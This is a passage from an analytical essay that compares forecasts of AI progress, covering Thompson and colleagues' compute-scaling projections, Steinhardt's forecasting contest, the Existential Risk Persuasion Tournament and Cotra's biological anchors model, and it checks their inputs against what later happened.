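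Thompson and colleagues replied in the revision that experiments on a single design miss innovation. Kaplan's team, for example, trained every model with the same method of adjusting parameters, so its results couldn't reflect the invention of a better one. A regression across the whole field includes such inventions. By that reasoning, the field should improve faster with compute than any single design, but some designs seemed to improve faster.

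Thompson and colleagues explained this by distinguishing scaling up from scaling down. They imagined a leading model that becomes useless if its developers remove a single operation from its training. On a graph, the model would appear to scale very well, because a tiny increase in compute takes it from useless to the best in the world, but the graph wouldn't show what the next increase would achieve. They compared this to a known problem in parallel computing, where a program can "scale well" across 128 processors and still be slower than an ordinary program running on one.

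The argument works against designs such as NASNet, whose small versions may have been poor, but less well against Kaplan's and Hoffmann's experiments, which were meant to find good settings at each size. Researchers can also test scaling up directly by fitting a curve to their smaller runs and checking it against the larger ones. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) takes the first of these steps for ImageNet error by fitting only runs below a chosen compute budget, which leaves the larger runs available as a test. The reply also leaves out the simpler explanation that noisy compute figures had made the field's line too flat.

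Gwern was right about the omitted studies, and the omission mattered. But including them wouldn't have supported an optimistic forecast for ImageNet. Like Thompson and colleagues, those studies found power laws with diminishing returns. Including them would have changed the forecast from an enormous price for a 1% error rate to the conclusion that 1% might be impossible.

Comparisons between unrelated models can still be useful if they account for differences in efficiency. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) analysed about 100 public language models together, allowing each family to convert compute into capability at its own rate. With that adjustment, results on simple tests predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would carry out tasks as agents. Thompson and colleagues assumed that every design was equally efficient, except in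 one check that let efficiency vary only by year.

In the 2025 experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, Thompson's group adopted the approach that Gwern had recommended. The results also support part of the 2022 reply, because experiments on small models alone would have missed most of the gain from the transformer.

### Must parameters outnumber data points?

Thompson and colleagues argued in 2020 that deep learning needs a lot of computation "by design" because its networks need more parameters than training examples. This premise does not hold for language models.

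| Model | Parameters | Training examples | Parameters per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student (2020) | 480 million | 1.2 million labelled images | 400 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | 0.6 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion tokens | 0.005 |

GPT-3 came out two months before the paper, so a counterexample already existed. The comparison depends on what counts as an example. A token is a closer equivalent of a labelled image than a document is, because a language model predicts every token and training corrects each prediction. If a 1,000-token document counted as one example, GPT-3 would have had nearly 600 parameters per example and Llama 3 about five.

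The fourth-power rule has held up better than its premise that parameters must outnumber data points. The rule only needs parameters to grow in proportion to data. They do under DeepMind's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, so doubling the text doubles the parameters and quadruples the compute. Developers who train a small model on far more text avoid this fourfold growth for a while, because compute then grows only in proportion to the text, until the model is too small to learn much more from it.

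The measured returns are also consistent with the rule. On the language-model curve that Thompson used in 2025, the compute needed grows with about the 6.5th power of the reduction in the removable part of the loss, which is worse than the fourth power. The false premise added nothing to the $100 billion estimate, because that came from the fitted line. But it made high costs look like a permanent feature of neural networks and gave readers less reason to expect cheaper methods.

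### What fixed benchmarks left out

The 2020 projections estimate a separate training cost for each benchmark, as if a developer would train one system to label images, another to translate and a third to answer questions. A general model's training cost is spread over all its uses. In the magazine, Thompson and colleagues did consider a system that learns from many kinds of data, which they called meta-learning, such as one system trained on dogs, cats and cars instead of three separate ones. They doubted that it would work soon, because image-recognition systems lost almost half their accuracy when familiar objects appeared in unfamiliar poses, so a system that covered everything might need an enormous amount of data. Developers did find the enormous amount of data that language models needed.

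Lohn and Musser noted that GPT-3 had learned to write passable programs and simple music without being designed to, and that many users could share the cost of such a model. They expected developers to respond by adapting existing models instead of training much larger ones. But sharing the cost also makes a larger model easier to pay for, and developers both adapted existing models and trained much larger ones.

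The benchmarks also didn't measure most of the benefits of later training. The 2022 revision counts compute from every phase, including the fine-tuning that follows a model's initial training. Teaching a model to follow instructions or use software therefore adds to its compute total but doesn't help it label photographs.

Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computation when it runs, letting it reason at length or make several attempts. Thompson and colleagues counted only training computation, which they called a lower bound because if training alone costs too much, the total must too. That argument holds only if a given level of performance always requires the same amount of training. If extra computation at the time of use can replace some training, a target that looks too expensive to reach through training alone may be affordable overall.

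Improving answers this way also has diminishing returns. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that on OpenAI's chart of its early results, each equal gain in score required multiplying the computation. The chart omitted the actual amounts of computation, so readers couldn't tell what an answer cost. A developer pays for training once, but pays for reasoning with every question. Thompson and colleagues' general point about steep costs may apply here too, although their model didn't include the computation used for reasoning.

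The most consequential choice was to leave generative models of language and audio out of the 2022 revision. Thompson and colleagues wanted precise error rates, so they required benchmarks with exact right and wrong answers. That rule is reasonable for choosing tests, but they used it to exclude a class of models, even though a generative model's error rate can be measured precisely with a multiple-choice exam or by having it write programs that a computer checks.

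"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" omitted from its sample the application on which developers were about to spend the most. This would have mattered less if the paper had limited its conclusions to the tasks it studied, but its abstract says that progress "across a wide variety of applications" depends on compute and is becoming unsustainable.

### From costly targets to slow progress

The wrong inputs and the wrong equation biased the ImageNet forecast in opposite directions. Correcting the exponent, the rate of algorithmic progress and the price of computing makes a 5% error rate look cheap to reach, but adding a limit set by data or labels to the equation may make it unreachable at any price. The two mistakes partly offset each other, so the forecast could still be right that nobody would reach the target, despite its poor inputs.

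Neither correction shows whether AI progress would slow. If the 2020 curve had been exactly right, a 1,600-fold increase in compute, the difference between GPT-3 and Grok 4, would have lowered the ImageNet error rate from 11.5% to 6.8%. The actual record was close to that, at 7.6% by 2023. A reader who saw only the ImageNet forecast would have expected modest progress from such a large increase in compute, and would have missed nearly everything it made possible in language models.

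Thompson's informal forecast was much better than his team's equations. In October 2020 he told the technology site Synced (2020) that the cost of training would go from "millions or tens-of-millions" of dollars to "hundreds of millions or billions". He also expected fewer and fewer researchers to be able to continue. Both predictions were good. His mistake was to conclude that such costs would leave researchers little choice but to turn to more efficient methods.

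Predicting when training will become too expensive requires an estimate of what a better model is worth, and neither group made one. Thompson and colleagues estimated the cost of improving benchmark scores, which earn no money themselves. Lohn and Musser compared the cost of training runs with that of a fusion laboratory, a particle search and a Moon programme, which governments fund without expecting to sell the results. A company that expects hundreds of millions of customers has a different spending limit, which rises as its models become more useful.

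## Did other forecasters of those years do better?

Most other forecasters of those years also underestimated AI progress, including professional forecasters who weren't arguing for a position. Even Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report was the best-known forecast of AI's long-term growth, assumed slower progress in algorithms than Lohn and Musser did. She did much better on spending, because she considered what companies could afford and what they stood to gain.

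### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, launched a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. One test was MMLU, and another was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The other two tested how well a system could recognise actions in short videos and how well it could recognise small pictures altered to fool it. The forecasters gave probabilities for all possible scores, so Steinhardt could check whether each result fell within the range they had thought 90% likely.

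| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score | Inside the 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Video (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Altered pictures (CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

The forecast for MATH missed by so much partly because of timing. The record was about 7% until Google's model Minerva scored 50.3%, a result that came out on the day of the deadline. A day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the next year's result left little doubt that the forecasters had underestimated progress. They had predicted 21% for June 2023, and the record by then was 69.6%, according to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), already well above the 52% they had predicted for 2025.

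The contest's forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prize money came to about $80 per person for each test, spread over four years. Hypermind's software also limited how uncertain a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, who describes the contest in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022*, finished slightly above the middle of the field despite missing badly on two questions. He thought that without the software's limit, his range for MMLU might have included the result, but his range for MATH almost certainly would not have.

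Better-paid forecasters were surprised too. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026 without any such limit. They put only about a 25% chance on a score above 50.3%, even with four more years to reach it. AI researchers would probably have done no better. Steinhardt had thought the crowd's forecast for 2025 surprisingly high, and someone had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

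In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU for the following year. Both results fell well within his range, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining the methods of two existing models would already have given 74.2%.

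Steinhardt had also written down his reasons, so he could check whether he had been right by luck. He had correctly expected larger models to produce most of the gain on MMLU. He had named most of the sources of improvement on MATH, but had forgotten that developers would train the larger models on more data. He warned that two questions were very little evidence of his skill.

### Superforecasters and experts

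The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, generalists with unusually good forecasting records, and 89 were experts on AI and other threats to humanity. They made forecasts, argued about them in teams, and could then revise them.

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* QuALITY tests how well a model understands long passages. The last row is about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students in which AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

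| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but they too gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. Some of their advantage may have come from following the news. In the first round, the superforecasters were 95% confident that the MATH record would be no higher than 55% in 2024. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to predict Minerva's score, which came out shortly before first-round forecasts were due. He suggests that the experts may have heard about it in time.

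The experts may also have been more optimistic about their own field whether or not optimism was justified, as the climate questions suggest. The median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among climate experts. The actual price was $7.50. Both groups also expected far more carbon capture from the air than took place, and the experts were again further off. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but this made only the AI experts more accurate.

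Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and continuing the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that these rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Assuming no change would have produced very inaccurate forecasts for MATH, where scores rose quickly.

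The tournament also asked about training costs, and the superforecasters made a worse error there than the skeptics. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. GPT-4 passed that in March 2023, even on the lowest estimate of its cost. Hadshar calculates from their forecasts for 2024 and 2050 that they expected spending to double only every 8.4 years. At that rate, the most expensive run of 2050 would cost about $300 million, well below what xAI spent on Grok 4 in 2025.

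These forecasters gave many of the same reasons as the skeptics. Some teams argued that growth in training costs could not continue for many more years, that a shortage of text would keep language models small, and that costs had been stable at around $10 million. Others correctly expected competition and the value of AI products to push spending up. But many forecasters had started from the current cost and applied a modest multiplier.

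### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra wrote her report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She first estimated how much compute this would take with 2020 methods, using comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime. Then she projected how much computing a dollar would buy, how much companies would spend, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the compute needed. Her median date was 2050.

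The skeptics had to estimate those same three trends for their forecasts. The tournament's questions were not identical to Cotra's, so its column is only roughly comparable.

| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for computing per dollar to double | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 to 2.6 years |
| Time for the compute needed to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years (image recognition only) | 5 to 12 months on most estimates |
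| Most expensive training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | About $490 million in 2025 |

Cotra was nearly right about how fast computing would get cheaper, but she later concluded that her starting price had been much too high. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she multiplied her estimate of the computation a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly ten. She had based the original estimate on an old chip, ignored the discounts that large companies get, and assumed that developers achieved only a third of a chip's rated speed.

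That correction may have gone too far. Her original figures imply 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025, and her revised figures imply 3.8 × 10¹⁸. Grok 4's training run used roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. By that measure, her original forecast was 2.5 times too low and her revised forecast was nearly four times too high. Hadshar, using an Epoch AI estimate of hardware prices from 2023, had concluded that even the revised forecast was too low. A single training run may be unrepresentative, and its cost covers more than the chips, so it's hard to say which forecast was closer.

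Her largest error was about algorithms. Like Lohn and Musser, she relied on the decline in the compute needed to match AlexNet. But she assumed slower progress towards transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test with a clear score but not on such a broad goal. The argument was reasonable, but the adjustment took her estimate further from the later measurements. The AlexNet rate was already too low because it measures progress on an easy target, as *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) points out.

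Alexander puts her assumption at 30% a year and the actual rate at 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow about 4-fold at 30% and about 240-fold at 200%, so this one input was wrong by a factor of 65. Even if many of the gains appear only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, her forecast should have included them, because she was predicting what developers could do with rapidly growing budgets. She had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

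Cotra's method was best on spending. She looked at how much cash the leading technology companies held, how much they might borrow, and how much a company would risk if it expected to build a transformative system. She assumed that spending on a single training run would double about every two years after 2025 and eventually level off at about 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a limit based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Lohn and Musser used Apollo to show how soon the compute trendline would become unaffordable, while Cotra treated spending on that scale as something a rich society might pay for if the result were valuable enough.

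### How Cotra revised her dates

By August 2022 Cotra had moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040, and put the chance of it arriving by 2030 at about 15%. She moved it mainly because she had changed her view of what AI would have to do to be transformative, not because any of the three trends had changed. She now thought that automating AI research would be enough, since such a system could speed up its own further development, and that it would be easier to train than one that could do nearly all remote work. She also noted that deep learning had not "hit a wall" in the intervening two years.

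Alexander argues that correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress would have brought the original forecast very close to today's expectations. He cites a date of 2030 from a recalculation of Tom Davidson's later model with measured inputs. But *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a 2025 recalculation of Davidson's model, found that measured growth in compute and algorithms moved its date for automating the whole economy only from 2040 to late 2034. Getting to about 2030 also required lowering the estimate of the compute needed from 10³⁶ to about 10³² FLOP. That lower estimate rested on a judgement that the AI systems of 2024 could automate between 1 and 10% of AI research tasks.

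*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* makes a similar criticism of Cotra, arguing that estimating the compute requirement was the hard part of the problem and that she got it seriously wrong. One commenter on Hadshar's post replaced her estimate with one that seemed more reasonable, kept all her other inputs, and also got a median of about 2030. Two quite different corrections therefore lead to similar dates, so a plausible date doesn't show which assumption was wrong.

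The model is just as sensitive in the other direction. Hadshar found that its median moved to about 2090 with the superforecasters' inputs on prices, spending and algorithms. The superforecasters themselves were even more skeptical, and not entirely consistent. They gave a 3.75% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance of this happening before 2100.

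Cotra has kept publishing short-range forecasts, and they have been wrong in both directions. For 2025 she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. For 2026 she predicted that the longest software time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, 2026). But in November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours, close to her original forecast. They used a new set of tasks, which she had expected METR would need to measure horizons that long.

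In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she estimated in August that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted in January. Mathematics was furthest ahead of her forecast, and several AI systems had just got perfect scores at the Olympiad. Progress on practical organising tasks was roughly on schedule. Nobody had yet reported an AI system planning a wedding from start to finish. She had put the chance of that being possible by the end of the year at 20%.

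### Forecasts that were too high

Cotra's spending forecasts show that people who expected rapid progress could also expect too much. In 2020 she thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a $20 million training run by the end of that year and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* points out that GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million. Her forecast included unreleased models, which she thought might be two to eight times larger than published ones, so GPT-3 alone doesn't refute it. Her forecast of a $1 billion run for 2025 is a clearer miss, since the largest public estimate for that year is about half as much. She had already decided in 2022 that such a run was less likely, after technology shares fell.

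Steinhardt's contest produced a worse overestimate on the question that Lohn and Musser studied. His announcement, partly reprinted in *AI Forecasting* (2021), included two questions about computing power as well as the four about test scores. In his own forecasts at the time, Lifland wrote that he was less confident than the crowd that OpenAI's rapid compute doubling would hold or nearly hold, because he doubted that companies could keep increasing their spending so quickly. The crowd also expected China's largest training run to exceed America's by 2025. Both expectations were wrong, as the largest known run of 2025 was American and used about a thousandth of the compute that the trendline implied.

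The same crowd expected too much growth in compute and far too little progress on MATH. Lohn and Musser, writing a few months later, were much more accurate about the trendline. Anyone who believed both of the crowd's forecasts would have concluded that compute was much less useful than it turned out to be.

According to Open Philanthropy (2023), a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had tended to expect faster progress than occurred. A forecaster who corrected for this supposed bias in Steinhardt's contest, which began a month later, would have done even worse on MATH.

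### What the comparison can show

These results are good evidence that the skeptics weren't unusual in underestimating algorithms or the performance of language models, but much weaker evidence about which kind of forecaster is best. The AI experts gave the four outcomes in the tournament between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplied together, those ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if the questions were independent. But all four depend on better language models, and a single advance could raise every score, so together they may provide little more evidence than one question would. Only five or six AI experts forecast training costs, too few for Hadshar to analyse separately.

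The forecasters also influenced one another. At least one tournament participant cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning not to underestimate progress, and Cotra said she moved her dates earlier partly because progress on benchmarks had been faster than forecast. Their agreement is therefore less informative than if they had reached it independently.

The record score on a test can rise but not fall. When forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH, the record was 6.9%, so their best guess could be at most 5.8 points too high but as much as 87 points too low. Big misses on a new and difficult test will therefore nearly always be underestimates, even if forecasters are equally likely to err in either direction. This makes the average size of the contest forecasters' errors a poor measure of bias, but it doesn't excuse them, because they could have allowed for a small chance of a very large jump.

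The choice of test matters as much. Steinhardt had helped create MATH and MMLU and chose them because they were hard for the models of the day, which left plenty of room for improvement. Records on the benchmarks that Thompson and colleagues chose have moved slowly since 2020, and the date they extrapolated for a 5% error rate on ImageNet, 2025, was too early. Forecasters in a contest on those benchmarks might have overestimated progress.

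The methods also fail in different ways. A contest produces a clear score, but readers may not learn why a forecast was wrong unless the forecasters publish their reasons, as Steinhardt did. Cotra's model could be badly wrong about the date and still be useful, because readers could replace her estimate of algorithmic progress when better data arrived. But the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out that the model was overconfident because she gave each trend a single value instead of a range. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander says many people now expect.

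A forecast's fame is weak evidence that its method works, because people remember the forecasts that look right now. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces Cotra's approach back to Hans Moravec, a roboticist who compared computers with the human brain. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning to predict it for the late 2020s. If it arrives then, many people will credit Kurzweil and Legg with the right method, even though Moravec had already used much the same method to predict a date that was far too early.
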